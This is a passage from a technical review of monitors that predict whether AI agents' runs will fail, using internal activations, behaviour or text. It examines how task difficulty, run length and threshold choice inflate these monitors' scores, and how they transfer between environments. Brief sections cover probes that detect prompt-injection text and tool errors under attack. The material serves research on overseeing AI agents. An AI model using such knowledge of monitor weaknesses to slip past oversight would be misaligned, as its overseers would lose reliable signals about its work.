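The same problem affects monitors that don't use activations. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each run to a sequence of action types, such as search, edit and execute, and predict failure from the transitions between them. They report an AUROC of 0.799 on SWE-agent runs and 0.941 on the telecom part of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. To check that their method wasn't just measuring run length, they compared the two on SWE-agent, where length scored 0.659 and the structure of the run scored 0.790. This doesn't rule out that the method is measuring task difficulty, because both scores are pooled and hard tasks may produce different sequences of actions as well as longer ones.

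Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method, and their version scored 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the original. After one turn, it scored 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within task.

The evidence is less clear for the 0.941. On tau2-bench, scoring each run by its task's failure rate gives a pooled AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 if the rate includes the run itself, and between 0.75 and 0.90 if it doesn't. With only about four attempts per task, the first version considerably overstates how well difficulty predicts outcomes, and the second understates it. Difficulty could account for most of the 0.941, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it accounts for all of it.

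### Longer runs and harder tasks

Length is the most familiar sign of a failing run, but task difficulty can make it misleading. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs, failed runs were longer when they compared the same agent across tasks, but shorter when they compared different agents on the same task. A natural explanation for the first result is that agents take longer on hard tasks and fail them more often. The second result is also hard to interpret, because the agents differ in ability and habits. An agent that tests its work thoroughly, for example, will have longer runs and probably more successes.

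Comparing runs of the same agent on the same task removes both problems. A length baseline using the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns beat the activation probes of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues on pooled AUROC. But its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503, so it was almost no better than chance at separating successful from failed runs of the same task. A linear fit to the activations explains up to 98% of the variation in length, so an activation probe can pick up the same misleading cue.

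### Later turns and weaker agents

Run-level signal grows as a run goes on, at least for some agents. Among the 63,657 SWE-agent runs of at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC of the behavioural predictor rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The same runs appear at both points, so the rise can't come from short runs dropping out. For the two open models, behaviour was uninformative early on, but the AUROC reached 0.656 over complete runs.

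A predictor trained on all tasks together might miss a run-level signal because difficulty is so much more useful for fitting its training data. To check this, the researchers trained another behavioural predictor only on comparisons between runs of the same task. It scored 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five, a small improvement. They didn't report the same test for activations.

Failures are harder to predict in stronger agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.662. AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These individual scores are noisy because the collection has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model. But the SWE-agent runs show the same trend: after ten turns, AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest.

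One plausible reason is that weak agents make obvious mistakes when they fail, while strong ones fail after doing nearly everything right. In an example from Mehtiyev and Assunção, an agent using GPT-4, an older model, introduced 28 syntax errors into a Django file and never ran the project's tests. On the 12 short tasks that no agent solved, the best agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases, but got the fix wrong. Detecting those failures would require understanding the bug. If this pattern holds, success probes trained on small models may perform better than they would on the models people now use as agents.

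### The same test on mathematical reasoning

Bulut ran a similar comparison on models that solve maths problems by writing out their reasoning. The models give single answers with no tools or environment, so the setting is quite different from agent runs, but collecting hundreds of attempts at the same problem is much easier.

Difficulty alone was a strong predictor here too. In a public collection of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut scored each solution by whether the model's other attempts at the problem were correct. Because 92% of the problems had only one other attempt, the score was usually a single yes or no. It still reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873. Published AUROCs for probes of early reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95.

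Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes, which Joey David had published in 2025. David's data had only one solution per problem, so it couldn't support a within-problem test. Bulut used a public dataset with 256 solutions to each of 128 problems, all generated by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller reasoning model. He trained the probe on activations from the first four tokens of each solution. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, very close to David's 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough of a mix of right and wrong answers, the within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527).

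It seems odd that four tokens could reveal how thousands of tokens of reasoning will end, and the results from later in the solution also support the difficulty explanation. A signal about the progress of the reasoning should get stronger as the model writes more, but the pooled AUROC drops to 0.678 after 8 tokens, 0.586 after 16 and about 0.55 from 32 onwards. The within-problem AUROC stays near chance throughout. Bulut suggests that the early activations contain an echo of the question, which fades as the solution continues.

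Bulut also looked for signals that a pooled probe might overlook by subtracting each problem's average activation from all its solutions. This removes anything constant for a problem, including its difficulty, and leaves only the differences between attempts. A probe trained on these differences and tested on new problems was at chance after 4 tokens and reached 0.556 after 32. Separate probes for each problem did well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 from the first tokens. In two of those three, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones, as if the model had skipped the reasoning. The model rarely got any of the three problems wrong, and they accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

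Like the agent study, this one is narrow in scope. The probe test covers one model and one type of problem, and Bulut had to recompute the activations with a compressed version of the model. A separate test on two other small models also found no clear gain from adding early internal measurements to a question-only predictor, but with only 33 held-out runs, it couldn't exclude a moderate effect.

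### Evidence of a run-level signal

Neither study rules out that activations carry run-level information. Bulut expects that it may exist at positions where a model has just written an intermediate answer, where other researchers' probes have reached AUROCs above 0.9. There, the probe can respond to a specific result, whose correctness varies between attempts. Bulut predicts that those scores will also shrink considerably once someone controls for difficulty.

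One early positive result comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), which probed a small model on synthetic logic questions after 48 tokens of reasoning, before it had stated an answer. On 1,164 questions, a few facts about the question and the model's token probabilities together predicted correctness about as well as the activations did (0.681 against 0.683). But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (confidence interval 64% to 83%).

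This probe seems to have detected how soon the model would answer. It did well on pairs where the wrong answer would come sooner than the right one, and was at chance (52%) on the other pairs. A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did just as well, so the information was also available in the text. On a set of school maths problems and on a related model, the within-question results were too close to chance to show an effect.

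For agents, the clearest evidence comes from complete runs. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) collected 50 runs per task from each of three models, on benchmarks for customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and kept only tasks with mixed outcomes. It used a separate text encoder, not the agent's activations, to turn the text of each action and reply into vectors. Classifiers trained on about 33 labelled runs of a task predicted the outcomes of its other runs, and the best classifier for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95. Task difficulty can't explain this, because every comparison is between runs of the same task.

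These scores are far above the 0.587 that general behavioural features achieved within task on complete LiveClawBench runs. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one notable difference is that Gill and colleagues trained each classifier on successes and failures of the same task it was used to judge. On a refund request, success may depend on whether the agent checked a particular order. A classifier can easily learn this from labelled examples, but it is probably of no use for any other request. Run-level signal may therefore be plentiful but specific to each task.

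Gill and colleagues also predicted outcomes partway through runs. With a strict confidence threshold, they could stop 45% of the customer-service runs early, and their predictions were right for 84% of those. For function calling, they could stop 37% early, and 90% of those predictions were right. In medical diagnosis, mid-run predictions were near chance.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for coding agents that tries to account for both task difficulty and timing. It reads the text of the run rather than activations. Part of its training uses pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, matched by how far along they are, and it raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. With a target of wrongly stopping 5% of successful runs, the monitor saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four models. For one of those models, it saved 20.4%,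 while a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. These savings are pooled across many tasks, so some could still come from giving up on hard tasks.

### Spending a budget on the right tasks

Whether it matters that a probe measures task difficulty depends on how the probe is used. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated an operator who had a fixed token budget for 500 coding tasks and could retry them. One policy worked through the tasks in order. Another kept an estimate of the agent's chance of success at each task, starting from a different model's results, and favoured tasks with a high chance of success relative to the tokens they required. With two million tokens, the first policy solved 53 tasks and the second solved 162. A policy given the true success rates solved 173.

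Stopping runs early was much less useful. Adding a run-level monitor to the better policy made no clear difference, and the researchers estimated that the monitor would need a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 to be worth having at the budgets they tested. The early monitors they measured scored 0.50 to 0.55. The simulation replayed recorded runs and gave the policies each task's average cost in advance, so a real operator would gain less. It also scored policies by the number of tasks solved, which favours easy tasks. Someone who needs a particular hard bug fixed can't switch to an easier one, and would still want to know whether the current attempt was failing.

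### What this means for a transferred probe

A difficulty signal could transfer between environments even if the model represents progress in completely different ways in each. Suppose a probe trained on coding runs gives lower scores to runs with long, detailed instructions, because those runs tended to fail. It is then tested in a web shop on ten runs of a request with one requirement, of which eight succeed, and ten runs of a request with four requirements, of which two succeed. The probe gives all runs of the same request the same score, and the longer request gets the lower one. Matching each successful run with each failed run makes 100 pairs. The probe ranks 64 of the 68 cross-task pairs correctly and ties on the 32 within-task pairs, so its pooled AUROC is 0.80, even though its scores contain no information about whether the agent is looking at the right product.

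The shared cue could also be more abstract than instruction length, such as a general representation of how unfamiliar or demanding a task is. Finding that representation in both environments would be interesting. But it would represent the task, and might form before the agent had done anything, so it wouldn't show that the model tracks success the same way in both environments as it works. Run length is another possible cue, since activations encode it and every environment has it.

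Differences in task difficulty can also hide transfer. A probe trained on coding tasks may rely partly on which repository the agent is in, which has no equivalent in a shopping environment, or on a cue that has the opposite relationship to success there. If the probe also picks up a valid signal of how the run is going, the misleading cues could lower its pooled AUROC to 0.5 while its within-task AUROC stays above chance. A poor pooled score in a new environment is therefore weak evidence that the model has no shared representation of progress.

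Bulut's method subtracts averages to remove difficulty from the activations before training the probe, but it needs several attempts at every task. Deleting a single "difficulty direction" may not be enough, because *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found in an exploratory analysis of reasoning models that difficulty is spread over many directions.

Gill and colleagues found some evidence that run-level signal itself may not transfer. They trained a small network to place successful and failed runs of the same task far apart, and gave it a few labelled runs of each new task. It worked on new tasks from the benchmarks it was trained on, but on other benchmarks it did no better than an untrained network, and sometimes worse. The network was given only the text of the runs, so the agent's activations might contain a more general signal.

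## Designing and scoring a transfer test

A probe can fail in a new environment because the model represents success differently there, because the probe's threshold is wrong for that environment, because the two environments define success differently, or because the test has too few runs. It can also seem to transfer when it only detects how hard a task is. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they design the test to do so.

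### Matrices, held-out environments and mixtures

In a transfer matrix, each row is an environment used for training and each column is one used for testing. With a code repository, a web shop and a simulated household, there are nine cells. The three on the diagonal show how well each probe works on new tasks at home, and the other six show transfer in both directions between every pair. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, built a matrix from seven datasets of factual and maths questions, which gave them 42 transfer cells. (Their rows are the test sets, so it reads the other way round.)

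All the cells need the same kind of split. *ActProbe* (2026), which predicts the failures of robot-control models from their actions, uses tasks seen in training for its diagonal cells but unseen tasks for the rest. Comparing the two therefore overstates how much performance drops when the type of task changes.

Another design trains the probe on all environments but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment. A cue that works in only one training environment helps less, so training favours cues the environments share. But if the probe fails, the result doesn't show which environments were incompatible. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses a stricter version with four tool-using applications. It trains on two, such as banking and Slack, tests on the other two, in this case travel and workspace, and repeats this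 for all six possible training pairs. Its probes detect malicious instructions hidden in text the agent reads, but the same split would work for success probes.

A probe can also train on a mixture of all the environments, including the test environment. This shows whether a single direction can work in all of them, but it isn't zero-shot transfer. Each environment has to be scored separately, for the same reason as tasks. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 coding runs and 80 of 100 shopping runs, a probe that detects only the environment can reach an AUROC of 0.80 over all 200 runs.

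### What to freeze before testing

In a zero-shot test, the direction, layer, token position and regularisation strength must all come from the training environment. So must the averages $m_i$ and spreads $s_i$ that standardise the activations:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{h_i - m_i}{s_i} + b$$

Replacing $m_i$ with averages from the new environment shifts every score by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same. Replacing $s_i$ changes the effective weights $w_i/s_i$, and therefore the direction, which can reorder the runs. Neither replacement needs labels, but only the first is a recalibration, meaning a change of threshold or offset that keeps the direction.

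The token position where the probe reads the activation has to be comparable in both environments. The last token of the agent's fifth action comes early in a 50-step code repair, but in a web shop that action might be the purchase. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) avoid this problem by asking the model the same yes-or-no question about every program and reading the activation at the end of the prompt. However, their tasks are single programs, not multi-step agent runs.

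Choosing the layer with the best test score flatters the result, because it uses labels from the new environment and rewards luck. If ten layers all had a true AUROC of 0.60, each measured with an independent standard error of 0.03, the best would score about 0.65 on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured it for models of brain recordings, as

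$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}$$

where $M_s^{\text{test}}$ is the test score at layer $s$ and $\hat{s}$ is the layer chosen on separate validation data. The penalty $\pi$ averaged 0.034 over 36 combinations of model and task, and reached 0.191 in one of them.

In ALFWorld, Guo and colleagues fitted their probes on 120 games, chose the layer and regularisation on 36 others, and tested on 134 unseen games, so the test games did not influence those choices. In the prompt-injection study, most layers scored near 1.0 on the training applications, so the researchers broke ties by taking the layer closest to the middle of the model among those within 0.005 of the best.

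Tuning on the test environment can still be useful as an upper bound. Azizian and colleagues tuned a more complex, nonlinear probe this way, and it did worse than a linear probe trained on the target dataset. This negative result is more convincing because the tuning gave the nonlinear probe an unfair advantage.

### The transfer gap

The transfer gap from environment A to environment B is

$$G_{A \to B} = \text{AUROC}_{B \to B} - \text{AUROC}_{A \to B}$$

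where the arrow runs from the training environment to the test environment. Both probes should be scored on the same held-out runs in B. It is tempting to compare the transferred probe with its own score at home instead, but that comparison can be badly misleading. Campos and colleagues trained probes on two Python benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has competition-style puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the AUROCs for whether a program passes its tests were:

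| Trained on | Tested on LiveCodeBench | Tested on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.656 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.697 | 0.688 |

The drop in a probe's score between environments can be a misleading measure of transfer. The LiveCodeBench probe scores 0.188 lower on BigCodeBench than on LiveCodeBench, but its transfer gap is only 0.032 because a probe trained on BigCodeBench does little better there. The BigCodeBench probe's score doesn't drop on LiveCodeBench, but its transfer gap is 0.147 because a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scores that much higher there.

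A small gap can also mean that neither probe works. When Campos and colleagues probed another model, gpt-oss-20b, to predict whether its own verdict on a program was right, the two probes had AUROCs of 0.507 and 0.478 on BigCodeBench. The gap was 0.029, but both probes were near chance, so a transfer test should report both AUROCs alongside the gap.

Ratios can also mislead when a probe's original advantage is small. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports how much of a probe's advantage over always guessing the more common label remains when the question set changes. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe had almost no advantage to begin with, so the reported figure of −14% makes a small drop look like a collapse.

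### When the ranking transfers but the threshold doesn't

Suppose a probe's scores average 2 for successful runs and 0 for failed ones in environment A, and 5 and 3 in environment B. In all four groups, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The averages for successful and failed runs differ by 2 in both environments, so the AUROC is 0.92 in both and the probe appears to transfer perfectly.

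The natural threshold in A is 1, halfway between the two averages. In B, nearly every run scores above 1, including 98% of the failures. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes above the threshold and the share of failures below it, falls from 84% in A to 51% in B.

An operator without labels from B could still compute the average score there and move the threshold by the same amount as the average. This works if half the runs succeed in both environments, but not if 90% succeed in B:

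| Test | Threshold | Successes above it | Failures below it | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, half succeed | 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| B, threshold from A | 1 | almost 100% | 2% | 51% |
| B recentred, half succeed | 4 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| B recentred, 90% succeed | 4.8 | 58% | 96% | 77% |

In the last case, the average is higher partly because more runs succeed, but recentring treats all of the increase as a shift in the scores. A monitor with this threshold would halt 42% of the runs that would have succeeded. An operator who knew the success rate could correct for this, but measuring that rate requires labels.

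Average AUROC can barely change across domains even when a fixed threshold produces many more false positives in some of them. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes for compliance, rather than task success, on every ordered pair of 20 domains. The average AUROC was 0.952 in the training domain and 0.943 in other domains. A threshold that gave 5% false positives in the training domain gave a median of 7% in other domains, but this rose to between 26% and 31% at the 95th percentile of pairs.

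A more cautious threshold also rejects more right answers. When Azizian and colleagues applied probes to a dataset left out of training, they wanted to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. The default threshold accepted 34% on average, and far more on some datasets. A method designed to stay within the limit on unfamiliar tasks cut this to 9%, but accepted only 24% of the right answers.

A few labels from the new environment may be enough to adjust the threshold. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studied language models that judge answers, and scored their probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Recalibrating on the original domain worsened the score in the new domain by 0.018 on average, while recalibrating on 16 labels from the new domain improved it by 0.118. Some thresholds carry over unchanged. In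 *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe and threshold from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, worked almost as well on the harder OlympiadBench as a probe trained there. But both datasets are maths, so this is a fairly near transfer.

### A robot monitor with too many alarms

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that a high AUROC can be a poor guide to a probe's alarms. Mahato and Ren tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, on five simulated tasks, 20 times each. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced successes from 57 in 100 to 17. They trained a linear probe on runs with the covered image to recognise the steps just before a failure. Within failed runs, the probe ranked those steps above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972.

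The monitor raised an alarm when two steps in a row scored above the 95th percentile of scores from runs with a normal image. It still raised an average of 3.32 alarms per normal run. Some may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 normal runs in the main experiment failed, but one alarm for each failure would average only 0.43 per run.

A change of environment can't explain this, because Mahato and Ren counted alarms on the same runs they had used to set the threshold. The main problem is that 5% of the steps in a long run is still many steps. Each alarm lasts three steps and alarms cover 2.63% of the time, which implies runs of roughly 380 steps, with about 19 above the threshold. The AUROC couldn't reveal the problem because it was calculated by comparing steps only within failed runs.

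The 0.972 doesn't measure performance in new situations either, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed. On runs with a shifted camera image, the probe scored 0.689 without retraining. The transfer gap is unknown because no probe was trained on shifted images for comparison. The robot succeeded in all 100 runs with altered colours, so there were no failures to rank against successes.

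### Comparisons a convincing test needs

A high AUROC in a new environment is much more informative next to these comparisons:

- A probe trained in the target environment, which gives the transfer gap. A version trained on only a few labels is useful too, since that is often the practical alternative. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, combined probes from five question datasets with one trained on 25 labelled questions from a sixth. The combination improved AUROC by 6.8% over the small probe alone.
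- A text-only classifier, trained on the words in the original environment and transferred in the same way. In one of Kazei's tests within a single question set, the probe for correct answers beat the best classifier based on the question by only about three percentage points.
- A score that needs no training. When Campos and colleagues moved their BigCodeBench probe to LiveCodeBench, it scored 0.697, while the probability the model gave to "Yes, this program is correct" scored 0.815. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) similarly found that an untrained score based on the model's attention matched a transferred probe, at 0.736 against 0.739.
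- A length baseline, also trained in one environment and tested in the other. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, against 0.881 for a probe. After removing the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still scored 0.842, so length explained little of its performance.
- A difficulty estimate, such as the agent's success rate on its other attempts. On LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached a pooled AUROC of 0.894 with past outcomes alone and 0.923 after adding the current run's behaviour. Another model's success rates can stand in if there are no earlier attempts. Across 500 coding tasks, the success rates of their two open models had a correlation of 0.863.
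- Within-task AUROC, which needs repeated runs with mixed outcomes. If the agent solves a task with probability $q$, then $r$ attempts include both outcomes with probability $1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$. For a task it solves 90% of the time, that is 34% with four attempts and 65% with ten. The prompt-injection study made a similar comparison by pairing each attack with a clean copy of the same conversation. On applications seen in training, the median AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.87.
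- Confidence intervals that resample whole tasks, because runs of the same task tend to resemble each other. Campos and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of problems and scored every method on the same samples, which also gives an interval for the difference between two methods. Kazei found two results on Llama 3.2 3B that stayed positive across 30 random subsets of the data but were consistent with zero after resampling individual questions.

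Resampling tasks doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of environments. Training a probe in each of three environments and testing it in the other two gives six transfer results, but these aren't six independent tests because each probe produces two of them.

### When success means different things

Coding benchmarks run unit tests, WebShop compares the purchase with the request, and maths benchmarks check the final answer. These differences alone can create a transfer gap. Suppose a probe trained on coding runs detects whether an agent is broadly on track, and that in WebShop 40 of 100 purchases are exactly right, 30 are the right product in the wrong colour, and 30 are the wrong product. The probe gives the same high score to every right product, whatever its colour, and a low score to every wrong one. If the wrong colour counts as a success, the AUROC is 1.0. Under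 WebShop's exact rule, it is 0.75. A probe trained on WebShop could learn to check the colour, so the stricter rule could produce a gap of up to 0.25 even if the coding probe detects whether an agent is broadly on track equally well in both environments.

Campos and colleagues trained some probes to predict whether a program passed its tests and others to predict whether the model's verdict on the program was right. Both sets used activations from the same yes-or-no question. From LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, the transfer gap for Qwen3-Coder was 0.032 when predicting test results and 0.159 when predicting whether the verdict was right.

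Leaving out unclear cases can raise a probe's AUROC, because clear cases are easier to rank. Li and colleagues labelled every answer to a factual question as right or wrong, but for maths they kept only reasoning steps that another model had scored as clearly good or clearly bad. The two sets of AUROCs therefore aren't directly comparable.

A failure label can cover different kinds of failure. Llama 3.2 3B declined to answer 62.9% of the questions in one of Kazei's datasets, and these non-answers counted as failures alongside wrong answers. Removing them reduced the probe's advantage over text-only classifiers from 24.9 to 20.8 percentage points, so part of what the probe had detected was the model declining to answer. An agent probe could similarly learn to detect giving up in one environment and be tested in another where agents fail by making confident mistakes.

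Researchers can address this by recording the parts of success separately. *CrossEnv* (2026), a study of agents that work across several environments, checks what the agent observed, the state it left behind and its final answer, and counts a run as a strict success only if it meets every requirement. With records like these, researchers could train and test a probe on the same part of success in both environments and see how much of the gap remained.

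## Transfer between agent environments

Researchers have tested trained probes on new kinds of household chores, a second set of code repairs, and tool use under attack. The probes often keep much of their accuracy, though in one case the AUROC fell below chance. Nobody seems to have published a test of transfer between dissimilar tasks, such as training a probe on coding agents and testing it on web-shopping agents. Such a test would reveal the most about whether different tasks share a representation of success.

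### New chores in ALFWorld

Probes score highest when the test data closely resemble their training data. *Goal-Drift Probes*, a 2026 workshop paper, studies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doing household chores in ALFWorld. Its linear probes predict failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC stays at that level on new task types but drops to about 0.9 on newly collected runs, and to between 0.88 and 0.90 on about 970 runs from a separate split of the benchmark.

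The probe's score dropped more on new runs than on new types of chore, which seems odd. The 0.989 may depend partly on something peculiar to the original collection, such as a layer that happened to score well there. The fresh runs may also be harder to predict. Training a probe on them would settle whether they are, but the abstract reports no such score. It also reports 0.97 to 0.98 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but this result repeats the experiment rather than testing transfer, because that model's activations have a different length and need their own probe.

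A probe could reach a high score in ALFWorld just by detecting how many steps have passed. An agent that finishes its chore stops, while a lost one carries on until it runs out of steps, so late steps come mostly from failing runs. The paper checks for this by removing the step number from the activations. The usual method is to fit a straight line to each position in the activation, as a function of the step number $t$, and keep what is left over:

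$$h'_t = h_t - (\alpha + \beta t)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ list the fitted intercept and slope for each position. After the subtraction, a linear fit can no longer recover $t$ from the activation. Failure prediction still has an AUROC of at least 0.939 at every layer, so a simple step count can't explain most of the result. However, the subtraction may leave some information about how late a step is. For example, if a position's value stays flat until step 20 and then rises, a straight line doesn't fit it well.

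The point three steps before a failure, like the quarter mark of a run, can only be located afterwards. A live monitor therefore has to score every step, and the abstract doesn't report how many false alarms that would cause.

The paper also finds a direction in the activations for each kind of failure and compares these directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Every pair has a cosine of at least 0.79, which corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees or less. The paper concludes that there is a single "about-to-fail" axis.

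Some of that agreement could come from the method. Suppose each direction runs from the average activation of successful runs to the average for one kind of failure. If two kinds of failure had nothing special in common, the three averages might be equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The two directions would then meet at 60 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5, because they start from the same point. A cosine of 0.79 is well above that, so the failures probably do have something in common, though it could be that both kinds occur on hard tasks.

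The abstract doesn't mention any comparison between repeated runs of the same task. This is a serious gap, because a probe can decode the task from the activations with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. Even on new task types, the success probe may be detecting how difficult the task is. The existing data may be enough to check this, since 970 runs would give about seven attempts at each of the 140 games in the separate split if they cover the whole split.

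All of these tests stay in one simulated household, just as Kaur and colleagues' held-out tasks stay inside ScienceWorld.

### From one set of code repairs to another

Silva and colleagues tested transfer between two whole benchmarks. They collected 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, with up to ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 731 in SWE-bench Pro. Whenever an agent changed the code, they saved that version of the program and later checked four properties:

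- **Well-formedness:** the program parses or compiles.
- **Full correctness:** it passes the benchmark's test suite.
- **Partial correctness:** fewer tests fail than at the start of the run.
- **Regression:** at least one test that passed at the start now fails.

Each label applies until the next edit, and the label before the first edit comes from the original program. The agents made 79,480 edits in total, with a median of two per run. For every property, Silva and colleagues trained probes at five of the models' 40 layers, keeping all runs of a task on the same side of the split. With shuffled labels, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.50.

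The table shows the best layer in each case. "Home" means the probe was trained and tested on the same benchmark, and "moved" means it was trained on one benchmark and tested on the other.

| Property | Model | Verified, home | Verified, moved | Pro, home | Pro, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correctness | Qwen3.6 | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.767 |
| Full correctness | Laguna | 0.727 | 0.669 | 0.732 | 0.645 |
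| Partial correctness | Qwen3.6 | 0.808 | 0.771 | 0.841 | 0.776 |
| Partial correctness | Laguna | 0.708 | 0.615 | 0.722 | 0.648 |
| Regression | Qwen3.6 | 0.721 | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.750 |
| Regression | Laguna | 0.678 | 0.620 | 0.745 | 0.626 |
| Well-formedness | Qwen3.6 | 0.587 | 0.531 | 0.737 | 0.564 |
| Well-formedness | Laguna | 0.571 | 0.553 | 0.779 | 0.532 |

For the two correctness properties, the transfer gap is between 0.04 and 0.09. The lowest transferred score is 0.615, slightly below the 0.63 that Silva and colleagues give as the bottom of the range. Picking the best layer after seeing the test scores inflates the transferred correctness scores by at most 0.02, compared with using layer 21 throughout.

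The depth of the layer matters much more. At layer 1, correctness probes score 0.59 to 0.74 on the benchmark they were trained on but only 0.50 to 0.62 on the other. What the middle layers add transfers better than the cues available at the start of the model's computation.

### Why well-formedness doesn't transfer

Silva and colleagues attribute the failure of the well-formedness probe to a mismatch between the benchmarks. Verified consists mostly of Python programs, and over 92% of its labels mark the program as parsing. In Pro, which includes more languages, the share is between 52% and 57%.

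Having few failures makes a probe harder to train but doesn't by itself lower AUROC, so the failures in Verified may also differ in kind. The Pro probes may mostly detect the programming language, since they already score 0.727 and 0.760 at layer 1, almost as high as at any later layer. Programs in some languages may fail the compilation check far more often than programs in others. Language would be a useless cue in Verified, where nearly everything is Python.

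In the other direction, the Verified probes barely work even at home, so there is little to transfer.

### What the correctness probes may be detecting

The probes may do well on correctness by recognising whether the agent has edited anything yet, an explanation that Silva and colleagues don't test. Every repair task starts with a program that fails some of the benchmark's tests, so full and partial correctness are always false before the agent's first edit.

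For example, suppose two runs each make a single edit exactly halfway through, and only the first run's edit fixes the bug. The program is then correct in the second half of the first run and incorrect in the other three halves. A probe that detects only whether an edit has happened ranks the correct half above the two halves before an edit and ties it with the half after the bad edit. Its AUROC is $(1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83$, about the same as the best full-correctness score in the table.

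Real runs have several edits at irregular times, so the true contribution could be much smaller. But knowing whether the first edit has happened would transfer almost perfectly as a clue, because the same agent program, mini-swe-agent, ran both benchmarks and the model edits files the same way in each. The clue also helps predict regression labels, since no test can have newly failed before the first edit. It probably doesn't help predict well-formedness, the one property that failed to transfer, because most edits to a program that parses leave it parsing. Scoring the probes only on tokens after the first edit would show how much of the signal remains without this clue.

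Task difficulty could also contribute, because the AUROCs are pooled over all tasks. Early probes were close to chance when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same Verified tasks, but those probes predicted how the run would end rather than whether the current program worked.

Even taken at face value, the result shows transfer only between similar environments. The projects and some of the languages are new, but the actions and the way of judging success are almost the same.

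### Predicting edits 25 steps ahead

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program up to 50 steps later. They estimate that this works up to roughly 25 steps ahead, a distance they call the agent's "latent programming horizon". For Laguna on Verified, the AUROC for full correctness falls from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead, then levels off at around 0.52. On Pro, it falls from 0.82 to 0.65 over the same distance, then levels off at around 0.60.

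This could mean that the agent represents its later edits long before making them, as Silva and colleagues believe. But a probe that detects only the program's current state could produce the same result, because programs often stay the same for a long time. If an agent edits the code at step 10 and next edits it at step 40, a probe that correctly detects the program's state at step 12 will also be right about step 37. Runs typically last about 50 steps and have a median of two edits, so such stretches must be common. The decline over 25 steps may largely reflect how long the program takes to change.

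The flat part of the curve looks more like task difficulty than foresight, since difficulty stays the same however far ahead the probe predicts. A better test of foresight would compare attempts at the same task, using only cases where the agent makes an edit between the prediction and the predicted step. The transfer tests used only probes for the current program, so they don't show whether any foresight transfers between the two benchmarks.

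### Tool use under attack

An attacker can also change an environment. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use banking, travel, Slack and workspace tools. They tested the probes on other tasks from the same four applications, in ordinary runs and under three kinds of attack, including prompt injection.

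The probe predicts whether a step's tool calls match the benchmark's reference, not whether the whole task succeeds. It uses the last layer's activation just before the model writes the call. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong calls, based on 270 to 380 steps for each combination of model and condition.

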